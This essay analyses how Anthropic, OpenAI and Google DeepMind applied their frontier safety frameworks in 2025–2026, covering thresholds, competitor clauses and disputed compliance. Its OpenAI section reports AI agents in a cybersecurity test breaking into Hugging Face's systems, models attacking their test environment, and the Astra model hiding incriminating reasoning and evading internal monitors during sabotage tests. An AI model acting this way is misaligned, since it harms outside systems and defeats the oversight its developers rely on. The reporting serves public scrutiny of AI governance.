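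Anthropic estimated in the public report that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) report in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written partly by a bot, that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. Because the estimate was so close to two, a small change in the definition could change the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

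METR also published a wider study of progress at Anthropic up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

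Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it could increase the risk, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

Five days later Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that the threshold had been met. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But in the filing Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. Two days later,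 Zinner and Beacon Bot found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic chose not to wait for clearer evidence, perhaps because admitting the threshold was met no longer forced it to stop. But the finding appeared in a securities filing, where a company can face legal claims for misleading investors, and that risk may have encouraged candour more than the new policy did.

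### What the old policy would have required

The old and new policies have different consequences for a company in this position:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least ASL-4, which would stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights | Ambitious security research; state-level protection is only a recommendation to the industry |
| Misaligned models | Probably a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Systematic alignment tests and AI monitoring of development records; a strong safety case is only recommended |
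| Safeguards not ready | No training or deployment, unless a rival's conduct justifies lower safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
| Public evidence | Summaries of internal reports | Risk Reports, with external review |

The comparison is inexact because the old threshold used a different measure. Version 2.2 used the "effective" training compute of the world's most capable model, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one year meant roughly a thousandfold increase. The November 2026 finding does not prove that such an increase had happened or would happen, although version 2.2 also counted projected progress.

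The old policy's detailed instructions for pausing also mention only ASL-3. Anthropic never spelled out what ASL-4 involved, though it promised to do so before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. Together with the policy's general promise, this meant that at the old threshold Anthropic had to have security that could withstand an attack by a state, stop, or publicly invoke the escape clause. Under version 3.4, it may continue without that security and without invoking the clause, provided it carries out its own plans and reports on the risk.

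### A delay that no rule required

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitment. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The prospectus supports the accusation somewhat. Mowshowitz read it as saying that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

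Mowshowitz had also concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He also announced a trial 14-day waiting period. He still considered halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

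The published policy does not appear to have required this. Version 3.4 says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its rules do not cover, but that commits it only to considering a pause. Anthropic would have had little reason to give up weeks of training time in a close race if the policy were only for show. It is hard to judge from outside how much time it gave up, since that depends on when training would otherwise have begun, but the decision is evidence that Anthropic's concern about safety affects what it does.

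This delay also illustrates the critics' point about discretion. Version 2.2 tied the length of a pause to the safeguards being ready, whereas Anthropic chose when to delay and the minimum length. It could choose differently next time without breaking its policy. Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise. He proposed laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Unlike Anthropic's own promise to pause, such laws would also bind its rivals.

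## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: competitor clauses, missing reports and a critical threshold

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework far less often than Anthropic has revised the RSP. Version 2, from April 2025, was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI first thought one of its models might have reached the highest danger level.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion, one of the original risk categories, did not meet these criteria, and argued that many problems with persuasive AI need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now handles persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

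These measures may restrain everyday manipulation, but they do not tie a model's release to the result of a persuasion test. The old framework did so by barring the release of any model that still scored High after safeguards. OpenAI had rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion in 2024, one level below the limit it later removed. Five months after OpenAI removed that limit, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

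OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is a fair description, since neither level had stopped a release. But the public could no longer use the ratings to see roughly how close a model was to High.

The new competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim. OpenAI argues that a reckless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own precautions can achieve.

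Public notice makes the clause hard to use secretly, as it did with Anthropic's old escape clause. But OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and it only has to be more careful than the least careful developer. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing it, because its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without any formal adjustment.

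OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as an improvement, with a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter, called the new version clearly better, especially because it covered misaligned models used inside the company. But the post also called the framework "totally inadequate" for that risk, and objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

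Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI had dropped a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left the change off its list of changes. Fine-tuning is extra training for a particular purpose, and testers use it to find out what a determined attacker could get from a model.

The two texts confirm Adler's account. In the first version, OpenAI called for tests on models fine-tuned for dangerous abilities, at least once for every doubling of effective training compute. In version 2, it drops the doubling schedule and mentions fine-tuning as a test method only as an example, for models whose weights it will release. OpenAI lists neither cut among the twelve entries in its change log, where it says it provides "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities.

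OpenAI did keep a demanding rule that testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses. It was also releasing models more often and wanted automated checks that could keep up, which gave it a practical reason to simplify its tests. It could have listed the cuts and given that reason. Adler had already criticised OpenAI for doing little fine-tuned testing on its newest models, so removing the rule requiring such testing looks convenient.

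### The case that the framework guarantees nothing

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by Sam Coggins and colleagues, uses affordance theory, the study of which actions an object makes possible and for whom. The researchers treated the framework as the object and examined what it means for OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. In their scheme, people can get around a request but not a demand.

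They also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled by MIT researchers. OpenAI prioritizes testing for only three of them, and within those three it leaves out dangers such as lethal autonomous weapons.

Their most useful findings are about who makes decisions at OpenAI. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice, and can act without consulting it. That person also makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. The board's committee may reverse such a decision "where necessary", but OpenAI does not define when that is. A chief executive with a compliant board could release a dangerous model without breaking these procedural rules.

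The sweeping conclusion in the title is less convincing. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework requires nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Any voluntary policy would fail that test, however strict its wording. OpenAI does write that models at High "must have safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, which is firmer than the "may" and "would consider" in weaker frameworks.

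The researchers also claim that by deleting its Medium capability level, OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities, though "allows" would be more accurate. Many of the 24 risks, such as environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, are outside the purpose of a framework for sudden catastrophes.

The study also makes a factual mistake. It describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as co-leading the board's safety committee, citing a post from May 2024. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and TIME reported that Altman would leave it. The board's oversight was therefore more independent on paper than the study suggests. The study still supports the complaint that the text commits OpenAI to little, mainly through its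 findings on the chief executive's powers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards required by its own safety framework, and so of violating SB 53. That law lets California fine developers who break their own frameworks.

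The dispute is about one row of a table, in which OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the requirement was meant only for models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said that it was complying with the law.

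On a plain reading, The Midas Project has the better case, because the requirement itself contains no such condition. OpenAI bases its interpretation on the neighbouring column, where it explains the danger that a model with cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get past the company's technical controls. That danger may well be why OpenAI wrote the rule, but a reader would not normally take an explanation of a danger as an exception to the safeguard against it.

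Either OpenAI broke a promise, as The Midas Project claims, or, if OpenAI is right, its text was so unclear that outsiders could not tell what it had promised, which supports the complaint about weak wording. OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance document until May, so in February the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the framework that SB 53 covers.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

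The same concern about models working inside the company returned that summer, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI restricted its research systems and paused some training for two weeks. It was still tightening security when it received worrying results for a different model, Astra.

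A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. In version 2, OpenAI's rule for such a model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

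Version 2 has no such standard. Its appendix describes safeguards for High only. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. The company then made its decisions over four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | What happened to development |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
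| August 18 | Astra may be Critical | Some Astra training continued, many tasks stayed paused, and the largest planned training run was on hold |
| August 28 | No new finding announced | OpenAI restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, while still holding back some small experimental runs |
| September 3 | Released as Critical | GPT-6 Astra became broadly available, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

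OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it came to its conclusion. The company deserves credit for acting before it was certain, since a stricter reading of "reached" would have let it wait until September. The framework also calls for extra safeguards once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Its best defence is that it had specified stricter controls and stopped the work that fell short of them, which is arguably what the rule requires. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements over several weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the standard was complete before Astra training continued, because OpenAI never published one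 as part of the framework. The evidence is not enough to show a breach.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and said that the security work had delayed its research. A company that ignored its framework would not have accepted these burdens, so this counts against the claim that policy is decoupled from practice. But the framework was not the only reason for the safeguards. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI might have taken many of the same steps without any threshold.

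When OpenAI released Astra, it had good evidence that the model was dangerous and some evidence that its protections worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built a chain of exploits that escaped a protected browser and ran commands on the computer. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

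Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

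The framework has no pass mark for any of these results, a gap SaferAI had found in every company's rules on misuse. The complaint about weak text matters most for Critical models, where OpenAI had to show only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and made that judgment itself, without a published standard.

The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of means-ends decoupling. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it then used on its public products would have prevented the incident. By that account, the company protected its products better than the environment in which it tested its most capable models. For High-capability models, its framework likewise required misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and a test may count as neither. OpenAI could therefore have followed those rules and still had the break-in.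 A critic could answer that the security controls for High models already included isolating workloads, in which case OpenAI may have fallen short of its own standard.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. Closing the team would not in itself break version 2, which gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership without requiring a separate team. But the timing would be odd, because the first Critical finding came a few weeks later.

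### The promised new framework

OpenAI said on August 18 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

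The September guidelines suggest the next version could be stricter. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Version 2 requires safeguards during development mainly for Critical models. But OpenAI called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". If the final text only requires developers to aim for them, OpenAI could proceed with a weak case and still comply.

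The delay matters because OpenAI has already released Astra, a Critical model, and any written standard it publishes now will probably be one that Astra already meets. That would be sensible if Astra's safeguards prove adequate, but it would also fit the complaint that companies write their rules around what they have already done.

### Google DeepMind's softer promises and late report

Stein-Perlman called Google DeepMind's first framework "weak and unambitious" in 2024, and the framework's wording supports that criticism. The company said it was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It described several levels of security and deployment safeguards but did not set a required level for each danger.

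Version 2.0, released in February 2025, filled part of that gap by recommending a security level for each dangerous capability. It also introduced safety cases for releasing models that reached a critical level. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, further improved the weak original text by extending this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

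Version 2.0 also introduced a competitor clause for Google DeepMind. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm that a rival has acted dangerously, announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's. Google DeepMind attached no comparable conditions, so its critics have a stronger case that the text leaves the company free to do as it likes.

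Google's most public dispute was about a missing report. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon made it available to free users, but did not publish a model card until April 16. The first card was short, and a fuller one followed on April 28. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety internally.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. But it confirmed that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

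The accusation fits the spirit of Google's commitments better than their wording. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they test their models and whether outsiders take part, but they set no deadline for reporting on each model. Google had made a clearer promise to the White House in 2023, to publish reports for all significant new public releases, but that had no deadline either. Publishing a report three weeks late is a modest failure to follow policy, and much less serious than never publishing one. Google's excuse that the model was experimental is more worrying than the delay, because a company can keep using that label for as long as it likes while millions of people use the model.
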